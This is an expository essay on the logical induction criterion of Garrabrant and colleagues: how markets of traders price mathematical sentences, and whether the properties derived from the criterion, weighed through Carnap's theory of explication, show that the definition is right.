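# Derived properties of logical inductors as evidence that the definition is right

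## Uncertainty about logic and the logical induction criterion

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave the definition and an algorithm that meets it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They designed the algorithm to make the probabilities computable and hard to exploit. They then proved that ten other features people have wanted from a good reasoner follow from these two, and took this as evidence that the definition captures part of what it is to reason well about mathematics. The strength of that evidence depends a good deal on what the definition requires.

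### Why probability theory leaves no doubt about pi

Mathematicians hold opinions about things nobody has proved. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but had no principled way to say by how much. Most people asked for the $10^{100}$th digit of pi will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd because the digit is fixed, nothing random happens, and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. Likewise, before trying any divisions, a mathematician will give a huge number $N$ a probability of about $1/\ln N$ of being prime.

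*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. For example, someone may know exactly which program a computer runs, and that it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but be unable to predict its output because they have not worked out the digit. Thinking alone would settle the matter. If the output instead depended on a coin toss the person did not see, the uncertainty would be about an empirical fact, and no amount of thought would remove it.

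Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Let $\phi$ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If $\phi$ is true, a long enough calculation proves it, and so "if 1+1=2, then $\phi$" is provable too, since a conditional holds whenever its second half does. But the laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. A reasoner who obeys them must therefore be at least as sure of $\phi$ as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of $\phi$, and $\phi$ must have probability zero. In either case, the laws rule out the sensible answer of ten percent. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

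Yuan sets out the same trap through axioms. Call an assignment of probabilities to sentences *coherent* if it gives probability 1 to a trivially true sentence, gives equivalent sentences equal probability, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\phi)=\mathbb{P}(\phi\wedge\psi)+\mathbb{P}(\phi\wedge\neg\psi)$$

for every pair of sentences. Each rule looks harmless. But given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to the trivially true sentence, so every theorem gets probability 1 from the start, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library. A theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman describes what room for doubt remains. A coherent assignment amounts to a weighting over all the mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the structures in which it is true. Such a reasoner can be unsure about an *undecidable* sentence,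 one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, because it holds in some of the structures and fails in others. A theorem holds in all of them. The name for this perfection is *logical omniscience*, and it leaves nothing for a proof to teach.

One response is to enforce the inequality between $A$ and $B$ only after someone has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 both made similar proposals. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the relaxed rule gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before then. A reasoner who put 99 percent on "the digit is a 7" for no reason would not violate the rule until the calculation finished.

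The other response uses betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that look fair at a reasoner's own odds but together are certain to lose the reasoner money. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat Ellery Eells's observation that this test is too harsh, because a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Suppose the reasoner sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookie who has already computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket and make 90 cents without risk. Only an omniscient reasoner is safe from such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore keep the betting test but weaken the bookie, who can use only strategies that a computer can produce quickly and must win an unlimited amount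 for the reasoner to fail.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The criterion applies to sentences in a fixed formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Each sentence $\phi$ has a share, which is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives $\phi$ probability 0.75 is willing to buy or sell such shares at 75 cents. A *pricing* is a computable function from sentences to rational numbers between 0 and 1, and a *market* is a computable sequence of pricings $\mathbb{P}_1,\mathbb{P}_2,\dots$, one for each day, so that $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ is the price of $\phi$ on day $n$. These definitions alone don't require prices to be consistent with each other, so a market can price a sentence and its negation at 90 cents each.

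Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner records its beliefs one column a day. Writing the beliefs down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, everyone knows that a sum of ones is even when the number of ones is even, but anyone shown a long sum of ones has to count them before saying whether it is even.

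The reasoner receives proved sentences from an external *deductive process*, a computable procedure that releases a growing finite list of them, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq D_3\subseteq\cdots$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner reads the database and tries to anticipate it, assigning probabilities to conjectures well before their proofs or refutations appear.

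The definition uses worlds to value shares in sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. A *world* is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language, and it may be inconsistent. The set of plausible worlds on day $n$, written $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$, contains those that make everything in $D_n$ true and respect the meaning of "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives. This filter is deliberately weak. It treats a bare equation, or a sentence that begins with "there exists", as an atom without inner structure, so a world in which 7+5=13 remains plausible until some $D_n$ rules it out. A limited reasoner can use truth tables to check whether a finite piece of a world fits $D_n$, but no computation can determine in general which worlds are consistent with arithmetic. For the results about a theory such as PA, the deductive process must be complete, meaning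 that the worlds it never rules out are exactly those consistent with the theory.

### Traders

A *trader* is a rule that each day buys and sells shares, and its order for day $n$ has the form

$$T_n=\xi_1\,(\phi_1-\phi_1^{*n})+\dots+\xi_k\,(\phi_k-\phi_k^{*n}).$$

$\phi^{*n}$ is the price of $\phi$ on day $n$, and $\xi$ is the number of shares, which is negative for a sale. Each bracket represents one share bought at that day's price. Someone who buys three shares at 40 cents and sells two shares of another sentence at 30 cents spends a net 60 cents. At the market's prices, every such order has a net value of exactly zero on the day of the trade. A trader profits when its trades are worth more than zero in the worlds that are still plausible, whether because prices later move, because a proof arrives, or because the day's prices are inconsistent with each other.

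The quantities $\xi$ may depend on all the prices up to and including today's. They are formulas built from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. In one example from *Logical Induction*, a trader compares the price of $\phi$ with that of its double negation. If the double negation costs $\delta$ more, the trader buys $\delta$ shares of $\phi$ and sells $\delta$ shares of the double negation. At prices of 60 and 70 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of $\phi$ for 6 cents and sells a tenth of a share of the double negation for 7 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the 1-cent difference.

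Formulas of this kind are always continuous: a slight change in a price changes the order only slightly. That excludes the rule "buy below 60 cents, sell at 60 cents or above", though a trader may come as close to it as it likes by tapering its orders across a narrow band around 60. In effect the trader sees the prices to finite precision. The condition looks like a technicality, but it is what makes the definition satisfiable. Prices for day $n$ will have to withstand orders that themselves depend on the prices for day $n$, and an abrupt trader could leave no price at which it stands still. If a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, then somewhere in between it does neither. (The same condition later lets a market put prices on sentences about its own prices without contradiction.)

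A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program outputs its order for day $n$ in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$, so the program may run longer on later days.

### Exploitation, with numbers

On any day, each plausible world gives a value for what a trader has accumulated: its cash, plus a dollar for every share it holds in a sentence true in that world, less a dollar for every such share it has sold. Take all these values, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days:

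$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\}.$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set, its plausible net worth, is bounded below but not above.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share each day. If the proof enters the list on day 100, the trader's position, in dollars, changes as follows.

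| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 99 | 99 | 49.50 | −49.50 | +49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.00 | +500.00 | +500.00 |

Up to day 99, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it spent. On day 100 those worlds stop being plausible. From then on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $49.50 while its gains are unbounded.

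The trader exploits the market whatever the date of the proof. If the proof had come on day one million, the trader would have had almost half a million dollars at risk, but it would still have exploited the market because its possible losses would still have been bounded. The criterion is lenient towards the market too. If the market raised its price to a dollar on day 1,001 and kept it there, this trader's gains would stop at 500 dollars and it would not count as an exploiter. A market can therefore satisfy the criterion despite any finite stretch of foolish prices, which is one source of the trouble that logical inductors have at finite times.

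To exploit the market, a trader must have limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains. A trader that buys a share of an undecidable sentence every day at 50 cents does not exploit it, because its possible losses grow without limit along with its possible gains, and no proof will ever decide between the two. A trader that buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 and then with 1,000, also fails. It makes money on every round, but the amount it could lose between purchase and sale keeps growing. A trader whose possible losses are limited does not need a sure profit. It is enough that for any sum, however large, there is some day and some world still plausible on that day in which the trader is ahead by at least that much.

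A trader can profit by betting on sentences that will never be proved. Suppose $\phi$ and $\psi$ are undecidable sentences whose disjunction, "$\phi$ or $\psi$", is provable in PA. A trader buys 10 shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. Until the disjunction is proved, there may be plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader loses the 5 dollars. Once the deductive process releases the disjunction, at least one of the sentences is true in every remaining world. The shares are then worth 10 dollars if one sentence is true and 20 if both are, so the trader has made at least 5 dollars in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. The simplest such pair is an undecidable sentence and its negation. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world from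 the start, so at these prices the trader makes exactly 5 dollars immediately.

To satisfy the criterion, a market's prices must therefore be consistent with one another even on sentences that will never be settled, because a trader can profit from inconsistencies among them.

### The criterion, and why something meets it

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and any market that satisfies the criterion is a *logical inductor* over that process. The definition includes no conditions on digits, patterns, calibration or self-knowledge, and it does not require the prices to obey the laws of probability. Although the traders must be efficient, the market need only be computable, and computing each day's prices may take arbitrarily long.

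A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders at once, so it is far from obvious that one exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. It follows that every theory whose axioms a computer can list has one, including PA.

The construction has two parts. First, given the order that a single trader is about to place, the algorithm finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, a rule that raises a price when the trader would buy and lowers it when the trader would sell, always keeping it between 0 and 1, must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader either does nothing or makes trades that can't profit, buying at a full dollar or selling for nothing.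 A brute-force search finds rational prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, hence less than one dollar over all time. Second, the algorithm merges all the efficiently computable traders into one pool. It lists them, admits one more each day, and runs each under every whole-dollar limit on its losses. It gives so little weight to traders further down the list and to larger limits that the pool can lose only a fixed sum. If any single trader could exploit the market, the pool could too, on a smaller scale. The algorithm sets its prices against the pool, which therefore never gains a dollar, so no trader in it can exploit the market. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment under Yuan's post, calls the pool a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable but not efficiently computable, which is how the market can resist every efficiently computable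 trader. It also makes the algorithm far too slow to use in practice.

### Sequences, and being right in good time

Most theorems about logical inductors concern sequences of sentences, and they rely on two further definitions.

A sequence is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down its $n$th member in time polynomial in $n$. If the members are sentences, the program does not have to determine whether they are true. For example, the sentences "digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ of pi is a 7" form an efficiently computable sequence, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values soon exceed anything a computer could count up to. The thousandth sentence takes only a few lines to write because it contains the function's definition rather than its value, but finding out whether it is true is infeasible. Polynomial time is a convenient choice of limit. Garrabrant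 and colleagues remark that a stricter limit on the traders, say $n^2$ steps, would give cruder inductors that run faster.

Suppose now that $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and $p_1,p_2,\dots$ an efficiently computable sequence of rational probabilities. A market assigns the second to the first *in a timely manner* if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a day $N$ such that

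$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-p_n|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } n>N.$$

This is a condition on the diagonal of the spreadsheet, which holds the probability of sentence $n$ on day $n$. Suppose the $n$th theorem $\phi_n$ in a sequence takes $2^n$ days to prove, and a reasoner assigns each theorem probability 0 until its proof appears and probability 1 afterwards. Every row of the spreadsheet is eventually right, but every diagonal entry is wrong, because on day $n$ the proof of $\phi_n$ is still $2^n-n$ days away. A market that assigned these theorems probability 1 in a timely manner would, from some point on, have to give them probabilities close to 1 long before their proofs appeared.

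The choice of the main diagonal is arbitrary, but it makes little difference. If a sequence is efficiently computable, so are the sequences of its even-numbered and odd-numbered members. A result that holds for all efficiently computable sequences also holds for these, so the market prices the original sequence correctly at a rate of two sentences a day. By the same reasoning, it has to be right about sentence $n^2$, or sentence $10n^3+3$, by day $n$. The definition sets no limit on $N$, however, so a market that misprices the first trillion sentences on the diagonal may still satisfy it.

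## The claim that the consequences support the definition

The logical induction criterion mentions only traders and their winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that any market satisfying it becomes well calibrated in a certain sense, learns statistical patterns, and develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. They argue that these results support the criterion.

1. Over many decades, people have proposed features that a good reasoner about logic should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen of these *desiderata*.
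2. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of them, computability (number 1) and approximate inexploitability (number 12).
3. Formal versions of numbers 2 to 11 follow from the criterion, so every logical inductor has them.
4. When many good properties follow from a single simple criterion, that is evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning. The Dutch book argument for ordinary probability theory is the model here.
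5. So the criterion "captures a portion" of what it means to manage uncertainty about logic.

The argument takes this form because nobody knew what would count as a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Researchers therefore listed features that seemed desirable and looked for conflicts and connections among them. The derivations are theorems, but the argument could still fail if some of the features are not desirable, if the researchers shaped the criterion to fit more of them than they acknowledge, or if deriving desirable features from a definition is poor evidence for it.

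Garrabrant and colleagues state the conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. They "believe" it in their introduction, call the derivations "evidence" for it after the list of desiderata, and write in their closing discussion that the derivations "imply" it. They also became more modest about the criterion as a whole, which they proposed as a solution to the problem in an abridged draft of August 2016 and as a partial solution in the full paper.

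Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, gave a shorter version of the argument in slides he prepared the same month. The slides start from four properties of a good reasoning process: a computer can calculate its probabilities, the probability of each sentence approaches a limit, the limits obey the laws of probability, and no sentence has a limit of 0 or 1 unless the axioms refute or prove it. The slides call these properties related because the criterion implies all four, feasible because an algorithm satisfies the criterion, and extensible because many further desirable properties follow.

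Without feasibility, the other results would be empty. If nothing could satisfy the criterion, it would be trivially true that every logical inductor is both well calibrated and badly calibrated. But feasibility is no sign that the definition is right, since many silly definitions are easy to satisfy. It is better evidence that one criterion implies all four properties, although someone who began with those four could have designed a criterion to imply them. Extensibility bears most on whether the definition is right, because it concerns properties beyond the ones the researchers started from.

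### The scorecard

The full list of desiderata, with the verdicts that Garrabrant and colleagues reach, is as follows.

| No. | Desideratum | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce the probabilities and refine them | Yes, by design |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the beliefs become logically consistent | Yes, derived |
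| 3 | Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly fit together before the proofs arrive | Yes, derived |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, a claim's probability matches how often similar claims are true | Yes, derived |
| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims at probability *p*, about a share *p* are true | Yes, derived |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme confidence without proof | Yes, derived |
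| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes, derived |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, predictions as good as those of an ideal, uncomputable predictor | Yes, derived |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes, derived |
| 10 | Introspection | A reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it | Yes, derived |
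| 11 | Self-trust | A reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones | Yes, derived |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No Dutch book works against the reasoner in practice | Yes, by design |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Confidence in "for every *x*" approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all the instances | Impossible together with 1 and 2 |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | No |
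| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its effort to claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a provable claim were false | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

No algorithm can meet all seventeen, because numbers 1, 2 and 13 contradict each other. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that Gaifman inductivity also conflicts with computability and non-dogmatism for any reasoner with even a very weak form of coherence. The score is therefore twelve out of at most sixteen.

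A "yes" in the table means that a formal version of the desideratum holds, and that version can be much weaker than the informal one. For example, the non-dogmatism theorem restricts only the limiting probabilities, so a logical inductor may still assign probability 1 to unproved claims on some days. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that there is ample room to disagree about desiderata that the algorithm meets only asymptotically.

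Approximate Bayesianism shows how far the two versions can differ. The probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is usually the probability of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" divided by the probability of $\psi$. On day 17, a logical inductor that has not yet learned that "$\phi$ and $\psi$" cannot be more probable than $\psi$ might price the conjunction at 12 cents and $\psi$ at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 100 percent and then prove that the market of conditional prices is itself a logical inductor over the original theory with $\psi$ added as an axiom. The conditional prices therefore have every property that all logical inductors have. This is a strong result about the long run, but it guarantees nothing about the conditional prices on day 17.

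At least one of the ten derived features may not be worth having. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves doubt whether a good reasoner needs full introspection. People seem to have implicit knowledge, which they don't know they have, and it is hard to say where the regress of knowing that one knows should stop. If introspection is not a virtue, deriving it gives the criterion little support.

### Properties missing from the list

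The algorithm was designed to be computable and inexploitable, so having these two properties shows only that the construction works. The ten derived desiderata are on the list, but the algorithm was not designed to meet them. Other properties match nothing on the list and look desirable only once someone has proved them.

Many of these unlisted properties concern expected values. Suppose $X$ is a quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms pin down, such as the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. The natural way to get an average value for $X$ from market prices is to cut the range into slices and weight each slice by the price of the sentence that $X$ lies in it. But a reasoner who has not yet worked out that $X$ has a single value might put high prices on several slices at once, and the average could exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define the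 expected value on day $n$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n\big(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}\big),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. They prove that these expected values converge. They also prove that the expected value of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expected values, and that the expected value of "1 if $\phi$ is true, 0 otherwise" approaches the price of $\phi$.

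None of the seventeen desiderata requires these results about expected values. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they turned to expected values "emboldened by our success with conditional probabilities", which suggests that they looked for the results after they had the criterion, though the remark may only describe the order of the paper. But they chose a formula that would behave well, so the results are partly due to that choice.

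Two other groups of theorems have no counterpart on the list. One concerns the probability a logical inductor gives to its axioms not producing a contradiction in proofs of a given length, and the other concerns its predictions about which programs halt. Logical inductors also learn to give theorems high probabilities well before the proofs arrive, provided the theorems form an efficiently computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the main appeal of logical induction, but it fits the list only loosely. The nearest entry is approximate coherence, whose stock example is only that a reasoner who knows a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input should not be confident of both.

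These properties were not on the list, so the criterion can't have been designed to produce them by working through the list. But nobody had committed to wanting them in advance, and it is easy to decide that a property is desirable after proving it.

### What the researchers were looking for

The list of desiderata appeared in the same paper as the theorems, so the researchers could have written it to fit their results. The material from August 2016 does not rule this out. The slides start with only four desirable properties, and the abridged draft has no numbered list and presents the properties as things logical inductors do.

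However, a list written to make the algorithm look good would hardly have included five entries that it fails, or may fail, to meet. Most of the ten derived entries also come from earlier work. Garrabrant and colleagues trace approximate coherence to Good in 1950, non-dogmatism about logic to Rudolf Carnap and introspection to Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, coherence in the limit to Gaifman in 1964, and the learning of statistical patterns to Leonard Savage in 1967. Demski stated uniform non-dogmatism formally in 2012, and the idea of calibration goes back at least to Blaise Pascal.

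The other three are less clearly things that earlier writers had demanded. For universal inductivity, Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which assumes a reasoner without deductive limits, and suggest that limited reasoners should copy its successes. For approximate Bayesianism, they cite Good and Clark Glymour for the point that full coherence combined with Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience. The weaker requirement seems to be their own. They trace self-trust to David Hilbert, but in 1902 Hilbert wanted a logic that could be used to justify its own machinery, which is rather different from a reasoner's confidence in its future probabilities.

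The researchers may have been pursuing a property themselves even if it has a long history. Earlier in 2016, Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Nate Soares had proposed a condition called *inductive coherence*, which has three parts. The probability of a contradiction must approach zero. In any efficiently computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next, the probability of sentence $n$ on day $n$ must converge. For efficiently computable triples of sentences of which exactly one is provably true, the sum of the three probabilities must approach 1. Every logical inductor satisfies all three parts, so the criterion implies a property that its lead author had been seeking a few months before.

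The same is true of statistical patterns. Two other papers from 2016, one on a problem called the Benford test and one on learning when feedback arrives late, had tried to formalize that desideratum. Several of the five people who wrote *Logical Induction* worked on them. Introspection was also an established interest of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where all five worked, and which in 2013 had issued a draft by Paul Christiano and others on related questions.

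The algorithm may have been designed only for computability and inexploitability, as claimed. It contains no rule that enforces calibration or makes the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive claims sum to 1. But the criterion could still have been selected for other properties. Suppose a group wants coherence and good statistical behavior, tries several criteria, and publishes the first that delivers both. The published criterion was then bound to have those two properties. On this view, the results about expected values are better evidence than approximate coherence, because there is less reason to think that anyone selected the criterion for them.

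Garrabrant and colleagues do express some surprise, but at the approach as a whole. They find it "perhaps remarkable" that their combination of Solomonoff's work with Gaifman's succeeds at all. With the basic sentences of arithmetic numbered, the algorithm receives only a stream of reports from a theorem prover, such as "8517 is false" and "92305 or 19666 is true", yet it develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic.

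### How far the Dutch book analogy goes

The Dutch book argument rests on the theorem that a bookie can make a Dutch book against someone if and only if that person's odds break the laws of probability. Anyone who accepts that openness to sure loss is a fault in a person's beliefs must then accept that beliefs should obey those laws.

The Dutch book argument uses a betting criterion to support the laws of probability. People object to a sure loss for its own sake, which gives them a reason to accept the laws. Garrabrant and colleagues mainly reason in the opposite direction, from consequences that people already find desirable to the criterion that yields them. The two kinds of reasoning can reinforce each other, and the laws of probability also had appeal apart from betting. But a Dutch book argument succeeds only if its betting criterion is already compelling, and "no efficient trader makes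 unlimited gains from limited risk" is harder to accept on sight than "no sure loss".

The usual objections to the Dutch book argument apply to logical induction to different degrees. Requiring the bookie to be efficient answers the objection that only an omniscient reasoner is safe. The objection that people can decline the bets is just as strong against logical induction, since Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market maker who must trade with anyone at the posted prices. A third objection is that consistent beliefs can still be absurd. Someone could be 99 percent sure that the moon is hollow, adjust every other belief to match, and never face a sure loss. This objection is weaker against logical inductors because the deductive process keeps releasing proofs. A market that continues to underprice an efficiently computable sequence of theorems will lose to a trader who buys them, even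 if its prices are consistent with each other.

Although Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the rule against Dutch books, their criterion is stricter in one respect. A trader with limited possible losses can exploit a market without winning in every possible case, as the classical bookie must. For example, the laws of probability allow a market's price for an undecidable sentence to sink towards zero, and no sure loss follows. But a trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar, and its holdings grow in value without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true, so it exploits the market.

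Non-dogmatism therefore comes from counting possible gains as well as certain ones, a choice the classical argument does not support. The analogy is also incomplete in the other direction. Obeying the laws of probability guarantees safety from Dutch books, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not show that a market with the ten derived features must satisfy their criterion, so some other criterion might yield the same ten features.

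### What it would mean for the criterion to be right

Calling the criterion right may mean that it is *necessary* (every good reasoner satisfies it) or that it is *sufficient* (everything that satisfies it reasons well). If it is both, it captures the whole concept of good reasoning about logic.

The proof that every logical inductor is well calibrated, in the formal sense, rules out two objections to the definition. If logical inductors had to be badly calibrated, no good reasoner could be one, so the criterion would not be necessary for good reasoning, and if only some were well calibrated, it would not be sufficient.

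Good consequences alone cannot show that a good reasoner must satisfy the criterion, because a criterion that is too strict has the same consequences. Suppose someone adds a clause requiring the price of "1+1=2" to be exactly 37 cents on the first day. Some logical inductors satisfy the longer criterion, since a logical inductor remains one if its prices on any single day are changed. Every derived property still follows, yet nobody would think that a good reasoner must obey the new clause. The case for necessity has to come mostly from the betting argument, which is supposed to show that being exploitable is a fault.

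The failed desiderata count against different claims. The published algorithm satisfies the criterion but is far too slow to use and cannot focus its computation on a chosen question, so satisfying the criterion is not sufficient for good reasoning in the full sense. Gaifman inductivity challenges the claim that satisfying the criterion is necessary. No logical inductor can have this property, so anyone who thinks a good reasoner must have it has to conclude that no good reasoner is a logical inductor.

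Garrabrant and colleagues claim only "a portion" of the concept, but the phrase is ambiguous. It might mean that inexploitability is one requirement among several, or that the criterion fully describes one part of good reasoning, perhaps the long-run behaviour of beliefs when the amount of computation they require does not matter. Critch (2016) was similarly cautious in the abstract of a seminar talk that November, where he called the algorithm a "candidate model" for defining good reasoning with limited computing power.

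Demski, Ben Pace and others make a stronger claim in a short wiki entry on the theory of Garrabrant and colleagues, where they equate high-quality beliefs with those that are computationally difficult to win bets against. Someone who holds this view can accept the algorithm's slowness, since speed is a feature of how a reasoner arrives at its beliefs. But the criterion also allows foolish prices over a finite stretch of days, which is a more serious problem because those prices are faults in the beliefs themselves.

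## When a consequence is evidence for a definition

A definition by itself is neither true nor false, so Garrabrant and colleagues could have given the name "logical inductor" to any class of markets without being mistaken. They could be mistaken only in claiming that such markets reason well, in a sense of "reasoning well" that people had before the definition existed. We need an argument to get from the theorems about logical inductors to the conclusion that the exact concept fits the older, vague one.

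### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

This kind of replacement is called *explication*. Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of a chapter he published in 1950, explains that a request for an exact version of a vague concept is not itself an exact problem. An answer can therefore be satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, but not right or wrong in the way that an answer to "what is 3 times 5?" is. The vague concept still has to be clear enough to work with, and people can clarify it by giving examples of what it includes and excludes. For example, someone might explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen, not the chemist's wider class, before proposing "sodium chloride" as the exact version. The desiderata for reasoning about logic clarify the vague concept in this way before a definition is proposed.

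Carnap sets four requirements for an exact concept meant to replace a vague one. It must be similar enough to the vague concept to be used instead of it in most cases, its rules of use must be exact, it must be fruitful, and it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow. A scientific concept is fruitful if it helps people formulate laws, and a logical one if it helps them formulate theorems.

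A definition can give up some similarity to the everyday concept in order to be more fruitful. The everyday word "fish" once meant roughly "animal that lives in water", and people who applied it to whales and seals were using it correctly. Zoologists could have made that concept exact, but they chose a narrower one, which Carnap calls *piscis* to distinguish the two. They did so because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have far more in common than water-dwellers do, so more generalizations hold for them. The zoologists changed a rule of language, but they did it because of what they had discovered about animals.

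The logical induction criterion is exact. It is also fairly simple, although its one sentence about traders relies on longer definitions of plausible worlds and continuous orders. Similarity and fruitfulness are harder to judge. A derived property counts towards similarity if it was already on the list of desiderata. Otherwise, as with the good behaviour of expected values, it counts only towards fruitfulness until someone argues that good reasoners should have it.

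A definition's fruitfulness should be judged against that of other exact definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes fruitfulness as comparative and says the new concept ought to be more fruitful than the old. But the old concept here, "reasoning well about unproved mathematics", had produced few theorems, so almost any exact substitute would do better. Counting theorems doesn't measure fruitfulness either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* observes that Carnap never explained how to count general statements when trivial changes can turn any one of them into infinitely many.

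For some concepts, people can state in advance everything a definition must do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes W. V. Quine's example of the ordered pair, which must satisfy the single condition that $(x,y)=(z,w)$ only if $x=z$ and $y=w$. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of the pair as the set $\{\{x\},\{x,y\}\}$ satisfies it, and so do others. Nobody needs to ask which is the true ordered pair, because the condition covers every use mathematicians have for one. Alfred Tarski likewise required an adequate definition of truth to imply every sentence on the pattern of "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

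The desiderata for logical uncertainty offer no such test. Some contradict each other, some have only been stated informally, and nobody claims that the list is complete. A definition could therefore meet many of them and still miss the concept. Peter Strawson raised a similar worry about explication in general, that someone who replaces a troublesome everyday concept with a scientific one may simply have changed the subject. A market that no efficient trader can exploit might be worth studying but still be a poor model of a mathematician who has one afternoon to work on a conjecture. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, judges an exact concept by the role it has to play in the theory that will use it, and allows that several may be adequate. On that view, the criterion could be right for a theory of how beliefs behave in the limit but wrong for a theory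 of what to believe by a deadline.

### Definitions that mathematicians came to call right

Mathematicians often talk about finding the "right" definition, and some of their reasons for calling a definition right are better than the number of theorems that follow from it. Tappenden points out in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that every statement $A$ has infinitely many consequences, such as "$A$ and $A$". A consequence is significant if, among other things, it helps explain why something is true.

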